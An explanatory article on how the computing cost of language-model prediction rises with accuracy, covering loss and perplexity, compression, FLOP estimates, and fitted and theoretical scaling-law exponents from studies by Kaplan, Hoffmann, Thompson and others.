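# The computing cost of more accurate prediction, and when machines will surpass humans at designing the algorithms they run

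## What does it mean for a prediction to be accurate, and how is its computing cost counted?

A predictive algorithm uses what has happened so far to assign probabilities to what comes next. A weather model does this for tomorrow's rain, and a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, does it for the next word of a text. Such algorithms have become far more accurate over the decades, largely because they run on far more computing power, and each further gain has usually needed much more computing than the one before. Until recently, people designed almost all of them. AI systems now do part of the design work, and if they become better at it than people, both the computing needed for accurate prediction and the pace of progress could change.

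### Error rate, loss and perplexity

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, start from the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Blue, green and clear are plausible next words, and refrigerator is not. A language model turns that judgment into numbers: every word in its vocabulary gets a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.)

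The simplest score for such a model is its error rate, the share of cases in which its top-ranked option is wrong. The error rate doesn't reflect how much probability the model gave that option, so when it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 51% chance gets the same score as one who gave it 99%.

Researchers therefore mostly use the loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. It is the average of −ln p over all the words, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The value of −ln p for a word is called its "surprise" and is measured in nats. Surprise is zero when p is 1 and becomes large as p approaches 0.

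Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that occurred. Their surprises are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079 nats, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.386 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. With logarithms to base 2, the surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, their average is 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2², which is again 4.

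Now suppose the model had ranked the right word first in only the first of the three cases, giving it an error rate of two-thirds. If more training raises the last probability from 1/8 to 1/4, but some other word still ranks first, the error rate stays the same, while the loss falls to 1.155 nats and the perplexity to about 3.2.

The score is only meaningful on text the model did not see in training. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared two DeepMind language models, Chinchilla and Gopher, on a standard test set of Wikipedia text. Chinchilla reached a perplexity of 7.16 and Gopher 7.75. They advised some caution because Chinchilla had trained on four times as much data, and more of the test text might have leaked into that data.

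Comparisons between companies are even harder because developers test on different data and cut text into tokens differently, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The three words above carry 6 bits of surprise in total. If a developer cuts the same passage into two longer tokens, the average becomes 3 bits per token, a perplexity of 8, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total surprise by bytes of text instead of tokens removes this distortion.

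### Why prediction and compression are the same task

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text, so a good compressor needs good probabilities. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes arithmetic coding, the standard way to turn probabilities into codes. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first words in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the word that occurred, divides that slice among the possible second words, and repeats this until the text ends.

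In the three-word example, the slice shrinks to 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64 of the original interval. Identifying a slice that narrow takes six binary digits, the sum of the three surprises, plus about one bit of overhead for the whole message. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the words. Compression can also be turned into prediction. If a program such as gzip stores a text in n bits, we can assign that text a probability of 2^−n and derive predictions from such probabilities.

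Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, Delétang and colleagues used it to compress patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's figures overstate the compression because they exclude the size of the model itself. Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but with the model included the total was about fourteen times the original gigabyte. This makes such models impractical for saving disk space, but the compression rate still measures how well they predict text, images and sound.

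### The part that no predictor can remove

The best possible predictor of a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. Its average loss is 0.693 nats per toss, which no amount of training can lower. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 90% has an average loss of 1.204 nats, and training could remove only the excess of 0.511.

Every loss has two parts. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) call them the irreducible loss, which comes from the randomness of the data, and the reducible loss, which is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that this split is an exact identity. The irreducible loss equals the loss of the best possible predictor, so bigger models and more data don't lower it.

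The floor is known for a coin but not for human text. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of it from the largest language models of 2020, and in November 2026 OpenAI still listed the unknown floor among the weaknesses of perplexity. The unknown floor makes raw loss figures hard to interpret. A fall from 1.0 to 0.9 closes a tenth of the gap to the floor if the floor is zero, and half of it if the floor is 0.8.

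### Counting operations

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data (2025) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store real numbers. Because a FLOP is an amount of work, chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second.

A modern language model is a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training compute is the total number of operations used to fit the parameters to data, and inference compute is the number used each time someone runs the finished model.

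Two rules of thumb cover both, and they go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to adjust each parameter so that the right token would have been more probable. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4 more operations. So:

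- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Running it takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a thousand-token answer takes around 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, a few billion times less than training.

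For Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about an eighth lower than the 5.76 × 10^23 given by Hoffmann and colleagues, but close enough for comparing models whose compute budgets differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

The rule fails in some known cases. It omits the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the context, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this work because their contexts were only 1,024 tokens long. By their formula, the omitted work would equal the counted work at a context of roughly 98,000 tokens in a network as wide as Chinchilla. The rule also fails for models that send each token through only a few of their many component networks, known as experts. For these models, only the parameters in the active experts count.

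Outsiders often don't know a model's parameter and token counts. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, describes a fallback, which is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak the run achieved, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. One version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, used about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 30% utilization, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

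The total also depends on which computing is counted. The EU's AI Act uses thresholds of training compute to identify models with extra legal duties, so the European Commission (2025) had to define what counts. Under its guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples of private synthetic training data and keeps the best 10 must count the computing for all 100. It need not count exploratory experiments that only teach its staff something. Such experiments make up much of a developer's research compute, which is the computing used for experiments rather than for final training runs or customers. A figure for training compute therefore understates the computing used to develop the model.

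### Power laws and small exponents

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For prediction it usually takes the form

reducible loss = (C₀ / C)^α

where C is the compute, C₀ is a constant that sets the scale, and α is the exponent. To halve the reducible loss, a developer must multiply the compute by 2^(1/α). Since the exponent sits in the denominator, a small one has drastic effects:

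| Exponent α | Compute for a 10% lower reducible loss | Compute for half the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 1.5 times | 16 times |
| 0.1 | 2.9 times | about 1,000 times |
| 0.05 | 8.2 times | about 1 million times |

The same arithmetic applies when the resource is data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a predictor that learns the bias of a weighted coin by counting tosses. The predictor's exponent is 0.5, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

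Language models are near the bottom of the table. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for training compute, with no separate term for the floor. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organization Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord explains that halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore took twenty doublings of compute, a factor of a million. Ord adds that the usual charts obscure this because they plot both quantities on logarithmic scales, where any power law is a straight line, so a reader who skips the numbers on the axes sees steady progress.

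A scaling law is a formula of this kind with constants fitted to actual training runs. If the formula includes a floor, the power law applies only to the reducible part of the loss, which is the part above the floor. For example, if a model has a loss of 2.0 and the floor is 1.5, halving the reducible part lowers the loss to 1.75, and no amount of compute can lower it below 1.5.

### Stages of training, and methods that need less compute

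Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it is mainly what the loss measures. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for successful answers or actions. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that reinforcement learning gives the model much less to learn from per token, because it may give only one score to a whole chain of reasoning, whereas pretraining scores every token.

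Loss doesn't measure much of what the later stage adds. OpenAI concedes that a model's abilities rise drastically when it reasons in writing before answering, while its perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters. Researchers therefore also evaluate finished models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and capabilities indexes, which combine many benchmark scores into one scale.

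Better algorithms also lower the loss. Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a method needs to reach a given accuracy, and its growth is called algorithmic progress. If a new training method reaches last year's loss with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. In an example from Ord's essay, based on Epoch AI's estimates at the time, the compute of training runs was growing about fourfold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year.

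Until now, human researchers have produced nearly all of that second factor. OpenAI reports that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, and considers it conceivable that AI could produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This raises the questions of how fast the computing needed for prediction grows with accuracy, and what happens to that amount, and to the pace of progress, when machines take over the work of reducing it.

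## How much more computing does a given gain in accuracy take?

Published estimates of the compute needed to halve the error range from about 50 times as much to a million times or more, mainly because the studies define error differently. Most of the basic measurements date from 2017 to 2024 and concern models that are now obsolete, but researchers were still testing and revising the same formulas in 2025 and 2026.

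### Learning curves in four fields

In 2017 Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grow. They trained versions of leading models for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of a dataset, each roughly twice the size of the last. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best on examples held out of training. The work used about 50 years of processor time.

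Error followed a power law in all four fields. On very small slices the models could only guess. At the other end the team expected a floor, but none of the real applications got far enough to show it. These are the exponents, with the growth in data that each one implies for half the error:

| Task and measure | Exponent for data | Data for half the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words, loss | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |
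| Predicting characters, loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translation, error per token | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Speech, error per character | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Images, top-1 error | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Images, top-5 error | 0.488 | about 4 times |

Top-1 error is the ordinary error rate. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses.

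New architectures barely changed the exponents. Two quite different network designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent as each other, and so did two designs for speech. Switching to Adam, a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), lowered the error in character prediction by about 5% but left the exponent nearly unchanged. A better design therefore had the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed amount, and halving the error again still required the same multiple of data as before.

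Compute grows faster than data because larger datasets need larger models. For images, the best model size grew as roughly the 0.57 power of the amount of data. If compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, halving the top-1 error takes about 34 times the compute. The same calculation for word prediction gives nearly 60 million times the compute.

### Compute and error across published results

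Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* and regressed the error rates in them on the compute used to achieve them. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found that compute had grown with the ninth power of one divided by the error rate, so halving the error takes 2^9, or 512, times the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9, which puts the compute needed to halve the error at between 128 and about 15,000 times as much.

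The 500-fold figure refers only to the operations in a single pass through the network, though people often quote it as a finding about training and about deep learning in general. When the team estimated the work done by the training hardware instead, the exponent for ImageNet rose from 9 to about 14. The exponent also varied by task. It was 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for object detection, translation and named-entity recognition (picking out names of people and places in text).

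In 2022 Thompson and colleagues revised the paper, and their estimate of the computing needed to halve the error on ImageNet rose about tenfold, to more than 5,000 times as much. The new version covers 1,527 papers, but so few of them report their computing that the main ImageNet regression includes only 80 models. Computing here means all the operations of training. The estimate uses the exponent given in the text, 12.5. The regression table gives 12.1, which implies about 4,400 times as much computing, and the difference apparently arises because the text uses a rounded slope. Both exponents are far above the theoretical minimum, which Thompson and colleagues put at 4.

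This is much worse than the 34-fold figure derived from the Baidu curves. Thompson and colleagues have an explanation for gaps of this kind. A researcher who studies one family of models usually starts from a good design and shrinks it. If the small versions do badly, the curve is steep and extra compute seems to improve accuracy a lot, but the steepness shows only that the design shrinks badly. NASNet, a family of image models, appeared to need only a power of 5.3. Had that trend continued, a NASNet with the compute of one of the largest vision models would have had an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the record, but no such model turned up.

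That argument seems right but incomplete, because the survey also has a bias in the other direction. Its power law lets error fall arbitrarily close to zero. But some ImageNet photographs are mislabeled, and Hestness and colleagues count mislabeled examples as error that no model can remove. As the best models approach that limit, the survey's formula makes each gain appear to take more computing than a formula with a minimum error would.

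### How the extrapolations fared

Both versions of the survey extend their trends to lower error rates and price the result. In 2020 the projected bill for 5% error on ImageNet was 10^28 FLOP and about 100 billion dollars. Two years later it was 10^26 FLOP and about a billion. The later version also allows a direct test, since by then models had set new records. The 2020 table implies a certain compute for each of those records, and the 2022 fit gives another figure for the same error:

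| Task | Error reached by 2022 | Compute implied by the 2020 trend | Compute by the 2022 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 9.0% | about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | about 10^23 FLOP |
| Object detection (COCO) | 38.7% | about 7 × 10^26 FLOP | about 10^22 FLOP |
| Named-entity recognition (CoNLL) | 5.4% | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 10^23 FLOP |

The published projections are whole powers of ten, so each of these figures could be off by a factor of several. Even so, the 2020 trend overestimated the computing needed by a factor of about thirty for image classification, and by a factor of thousands or more for the other two. The exponents near 50 came from small samples, and later models used better methods, which a trend in compute alone doesn't capture. Thompson and colleagues never expected anyone to use that much computing. They meant the projections to show how much more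 efficient the methods would have to become.

The test is less informative for language. The record for English-to-French translation rose only from 45.6 to 46.4 between the two versions of the paper, on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, and the revised version no longer estimates a slope for translation. It also leaves out generative language models, which later attracted most of the money and saw most of the progress. The evidence for those models comes from experiments on the loss.

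### The laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found three power laws for the loss L, one for each resource when the other two are plentiful:

- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 for N parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 for D training tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 for compute C, in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

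"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that doubling a model's number of parameters lowers its loss by about 5%. It also concluded that most of a growing computing budget should go into making the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, although the largest had three times as many parameters as the smallest.

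In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and reached a different conclusion: parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They estimated the best balance in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula with a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the estimated irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training.

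Hoffmann and colleagues traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the schedule on which the size of each adjustment to a model shrinks during training. A run does best when the schedule ends where the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and read off losses partway through, which made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it was. Their models were also smaller, many under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model sized by each law, using 10^21 FLOP for each. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model ended with a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by the older law.

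The formula itself had a mistake in it. For Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the clue was that it recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had used 20 and the other two methods agreed with 20. The reported confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Lacking the original data, the team recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper, reading each loss from the color of its dot, and fitted the formula again:

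L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

One cause, which Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed, was that they had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so the fitting program stopped before it found the best values. The other was that they had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which is enough to inflate the third term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice did not change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis and also found the advice robust.

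### A million times, ninety times or fifty

Suppose compute equals 6 × N × D and the developer always chooses the best balance of parameters (N) and tokens (D). If the formula's two shrinking terms have exponents α for parameters and β for tokens, the reducible loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β). For the corrected fit, that power is 0.348 × 0.366 / 0.714, or 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178) ≈ 49 times the compute.

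| Fit | Exponent for compute | Which loss it halves | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | total | about 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.154 | reducible | 91 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.155 | reducible | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | reducible | 49 times |

Most of the gap between the first row and the others comes from the floor. A power law with a floor and one without can follow the same data closely over a limited range. At 10^20 FLOP, for instance, the corrected formula gives a total loss of 2.55 nats, of which 0.74 is reducible, and 1% more compute lowers the total loss by 0.051%, almost exactly the rate in Kaplan's law. By Chinchilla's budget, which is nearly 6,000 times larger, the rate has dropped to 0.014% because the floor makes up most of the remaining loss.

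By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.974 nats, of which 0.157 is reducible. Halving the reducible part takes 49 times the compute and lowers the total to 1.896, a fall of only 4%. Under Kaplan's law, the same 4% fall would take 2.2 times the compute. Despite its alarming headline figure, Kaplan's law therefore predicts easier gains for a large model, because it has no floor below which the loss cannot fall. If the floor is anywhere near 1.8, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss.

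The split of compute between model size and data matters more as budgets grow. Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla and divides each increase in compute the way Kaplan and colleagues advised. By the corrected formula, halving the reducible loss once takes about 63 times the compute instead of 49. Halving it twice takes about 8,000 times instead of 2,400, because most of the remaining reducible loss then comes from the shortage of data.

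### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents come from generic features of how networks learn, so changes in architecture or data alter only the coefficients. This fits the 2017 results of Hestness and colleagues, in which new designs shifted the curves without changing their slopes. The paper also proposes that, when model size and data are in balance, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute. Halving the loss would then take 64 times the compute, which is between the corrected Chinchilla figure and the original one.

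Researchers disagree about whether optimizers are an exception. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) compared five optimizers on a simplified learning problem that theorists use as a stand-in for neural networks. When the problem's statistics resembled those of natural language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 under plain gradient descent and 0.31 under the most elaborate method. If these exponents held for real language models, halving the error would take a model about 9 times larger instead of 320 times. Ramani and Jain leave open whether they do, and mention evidence that the advantage may shrink at larger scale.

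*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The optimizer determined how fast a model learned per step, but the best loss for a given amount of data fell with an exponent of one-third whichever optimizer the researchers used. In actual language models, better optimizers so far seem to reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor rather than change the exponent. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) built an optimizer that reaches a given loss with less compute than AdamW, the usual choice, which needs up to 1.4 times as much. The advantage held or grew slightly in models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. If the saving kept growing with scale, the exponent would be better, but this range is too narrow to tell.

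Other work questions the shape of the formula. *Skaling* (2026) fits several formulas to training runs that used little compute, then uses them to predict the results of 112 runs that used much more. The Chinchilla formula did worst near the best balance of model size and data, which is the balance developers aim for. Its average error there was 3.47%, which at Chinchilla's scale is nearly as large as the effect of multiplying compute by 49. A new formula, which combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan and colleagues' way of linking model size and data, had an average error of 0.60% over all the runs.

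*Meta Models* (2026) reports a similar result over a longer range. Its data come from Delphi, a series of language models that an open research community trained with a single recipe. A Chinchilla formula fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP missed the losses of seven larger runs, the largest at 10^23 FLOP, by 0.149 nats on average. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by only 0.018 nats, so careful extrapolation over a factor of 333 is possible, at least while the recipe stays the same. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different ranges can have different slopes. On this evidence, "roughly 50 to 90 times as much computing" is a fair summary of what it takes to halve the reducible loss of Chinchilla-type language models, but a weak guide to models thousands of times larger.

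### Are poor returns in loss also poor returns in usefulness?

Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox*, the source of the "twenty doublings" for half the loss, uses these exponents to argue that scaling has extremely poor returns, because the computing required rises with the twentieth power of accuracy. AI has still improved remarkably fast, and people tend to credit scaling for it. Ord's explanation is that developers increased their resources extremely quickly.

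The natural reply is that nobody wants a lower loss for its own sake. A small fall in loss may go with a large gain in what a model can do, and Chinchilla and Gopher are a good test because they had about the same training budget. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's better balance lowered the loss by only 0.026 nats, or 1.3%. But Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. With model and data in balance throughout, a loss reduction of that size would take about 2.3 times the compute. Seven points on a broad exam for roughly twice the compute doesn't sound like a terrible return. (The gains were uneven. Anatomy rose from 56% to 70%, and college mathematics fell from 37% to 32%.)

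A small average gain could hide a large change. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains ten tokens that decide whether it is right. A gain of 0.026 nats per token adds up to 26 nats over the solution. Raising the probability of each decisive token from 1/10 to nearly 1 would account for 23 of those nats. The Chinchilla results don't show whether the gains were concentrated like this, because they are averages over all tokens.

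But Ord's side can fairly reply that returns also look poor on measures closer to practical use. Thompson and colleagues used error rates on actual tasks and still found that halving the error rate on ImageNet took thousands of times as much compute. The increase does depend on the measure. In the Baidu experiments, the same image models needed 9 times as much data to halve one error rate and 4 times as much to halve another. But every measure in that study followed a power law, so each further halving multiplied the data needed again.

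The reply to Ord seems most promising for long tasks, because small errors compound. If a model fails at 1% of steps and any failure ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can handle. If failures per step fell in line with the reducible loss, which is a big assumption, each doubling would take about 49 times the compute. Task length would still follow a power law in compute with a small exponent. The extra compute would be worthwhile only if a task twice as long were worth far more than twice as much, as it may be when the longer task is a whole job and the shorter one is a fragment that a person has to finish.

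The scaling laws can't settle this, because they don't include the value of an answer. Researchers can at least measure how many more correct answers extra computing yields. But small models may solve almost nothing on a hard test, which leaves no trend to extend to larger ones. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models hints of varying strength and fits one formula to their accuracy across all levels of compute and hinting. It then sets the hints to zero in the formula to predict how accurate larger models will be without help. Its tests include AIME, a mathematics competition, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

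## Why does the cost rise so steeply?

The steep rise is partly due to ordinary statistics. A pollster needs four times the data to halve the error. Deep learning needs additional computing for reasons specific to the method, and weather forecasting needs more because the weather is chaotic.

### The fourth-power minimum

Thompson and colleagues derive a theoretical minimum for deep learning from the pollster's rule:

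1. To halve its typical (root-mean-square) error, a network needs at least 4 times the data.
2. Deep networks work best with more parameters than data points, so the number of parameters also has to grow 4 times. NoisyStudent, the leading image classifier of 2020, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million photographs.
3. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so it grows 4 × 4 = 16 times.

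If performance means one divided by the error, doubling it takes at least 16 times the compute, so compute grows at least with the fourth power of performance. Thompson and colleagues admit that this is a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its second step doesn't quite fit language models, since Chinchilla had far fewer parameters than training tokens. But the argument still holds as long as parameters and tokens grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

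The minimum depends on the measure of error. Squared error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, and so does the reducible loss once a model's probabilities are close to the true ones. By the same argument, halving the reducible loss should take only twice the data and 4 times the compute, but the corrected Chinchilla formula gives 49 times the compute.

Thompson and colleagues simulated a problem in which only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affect the outcome, to show how much more computation a flexible model needs. A model with exactly the right 10 factors needs 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a flexible model with all 1,000 needs 1,500. Regularization, a penalty that pushes useless parameters toward zero, lowers that to 175. But the computer still has to fit all 1,000 parameters, so if the work is parameters times observations, the flexible model takes 175,000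 units instead of 150. If an expert picks 9 right factors and a wrong one, the resulting model does well with few observations but then stops improving, and the flexible model overtakes it. Deep learning is useful because nobody has to know in advance which factors matter, and it needs so much computation for the same reason.

### Data with many dimensions

The pollster's rule assumes that the quantity being estimated stays the same and that more data only averages out noise. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) calls this the variance-limited regime. In this regime, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to one over the amount of data, whatever the architecture or dataset. Large models usually train in what the paper calls the resolution-limited regime, where they have not yet captured all the structure in the data. New examples then reveal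 new detail, and the exponent is smaller, which means the loss falls more slowly as data is added.

A geometric argument gives a value for the smaller exponent. If photographs of a face differ only in the angle of the head and the direction of the light, two numbers describe all the variation, even though each photograph has millions of pixels. The photographs therefore form a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of possible images. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network with N parameters divides such a manifold into about N cells and makes a simple approximation in each. If the manifold has d dimensions, halving the width of the cells requires 2^d times as many of them.

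Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces. A flat approximation to a smooth curve has an error proportional to the square of the cell width, so the squared error is proportional to the fourth power. The reducible loss behaves in the same way, which gives

α ≈ 4/d

for the parameter exponent. With 4 dimensions, halving the loss takes twice the parameters. With 40 dimensions it takes about 1,000 times as many.

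Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on "teacher" networks with random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate each teacher, and estimated d from the distances between neighboring points inside the trained students. The estimates matched 4/α almost exactly. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of training data. As examples are added, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example also shrinks more slowly in more dimensions. Their formula again worked for teachers and students, but the relationship was less clear on standard image datasets. Switching datasets or adding noise to the images changed the exponent a lot, while merging the classes into broader ones did not. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on how they are labeled.

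### Rare patterns and crowded networks

Other theories start from how often patterns occur. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the ones it can use most often. If the frequency of the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), the reducible loss after learning n quanta is proportional to n^−α. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, α is the exponent for parameters too. The exponent for data is lower, α/(α+1), because a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, and later quanta are rarer.

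For example, if α is 1, the model must learn twice as many quanta to halve the reducible loss, so it needs twice the parameters. The rarest of those quanta occurs a quarter as often as the rarest one it needed before, so it also needs 4 times the data.

To test whether this could happen, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. A smooth scaling law can therefore be the sum of many abrupt improvements.

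Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trace the exponent to a shortage of dimensions inside the network. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. A space with m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, a few thousand at most in typical models, but the vocabulary alone has more than 50,000 tokens. So the model represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and the features interfere with one another. If far more than m directions are spread as evenly as possible, the square of their typical overlap is about 1/m. The loss from interference is proportional to that square, so doubling the width halves this loss.

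In a toy network, Liu and colleagues could adjust the amount of superposition. When there was little, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies of the features did, much as in the quantization model. When there was a lot, the exponent for width stayed near 1 for many different frequency distributions. (Doubling the width is expensive, though. In the Chinchilla models it went with about 5.7 times the parameters.)

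A theory from 2026 derives the exponent for data from the text itself. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that words far apart are less correlated than neighboring ones:

- At a distance of n tokens, the correlation falls as n^−β.
- A model can detect a correlation only if it stands out from the random noise in the training data, and this noise falls as one over the square root of the number of tokens, D. The usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
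- A longer context makes the next token less uncertain, and the remaining excess uncertainty falls as n^−γ.

Together these give a data exponent of γ/(2β), with nothing left to fit.

### How the theories do on real language

| Theory | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | parameter exponent of about 0.044 or less, from at least 90 dimensions | 0.076 |
| Michaud and colleagues | slope of −1.08 for the frequencies of quanta | −1.24, uncertain by at least 0.2 |
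| Liu and colleagues | width exponent of 1 | 0.91 ± 0.04 in four model families, 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | data exponent of 0.185 for short stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles | compatible with both, within the margins of error |

The dimension theory fits language poorly. It predicts an exponent of 0.044, at which halving the loss would take about 6 million times as many parameters. The measured exponent is 0.076, at which it takes about 9,000 times as many. Sharma and Kaplan point out that 4/d is strictly a lower limit for the exponent, which can be higher if the data have a simple structure, for example if they split into independent parts. The result for language is consistent with that limit, but it doesn't confirm that the exponent equals 4/d.

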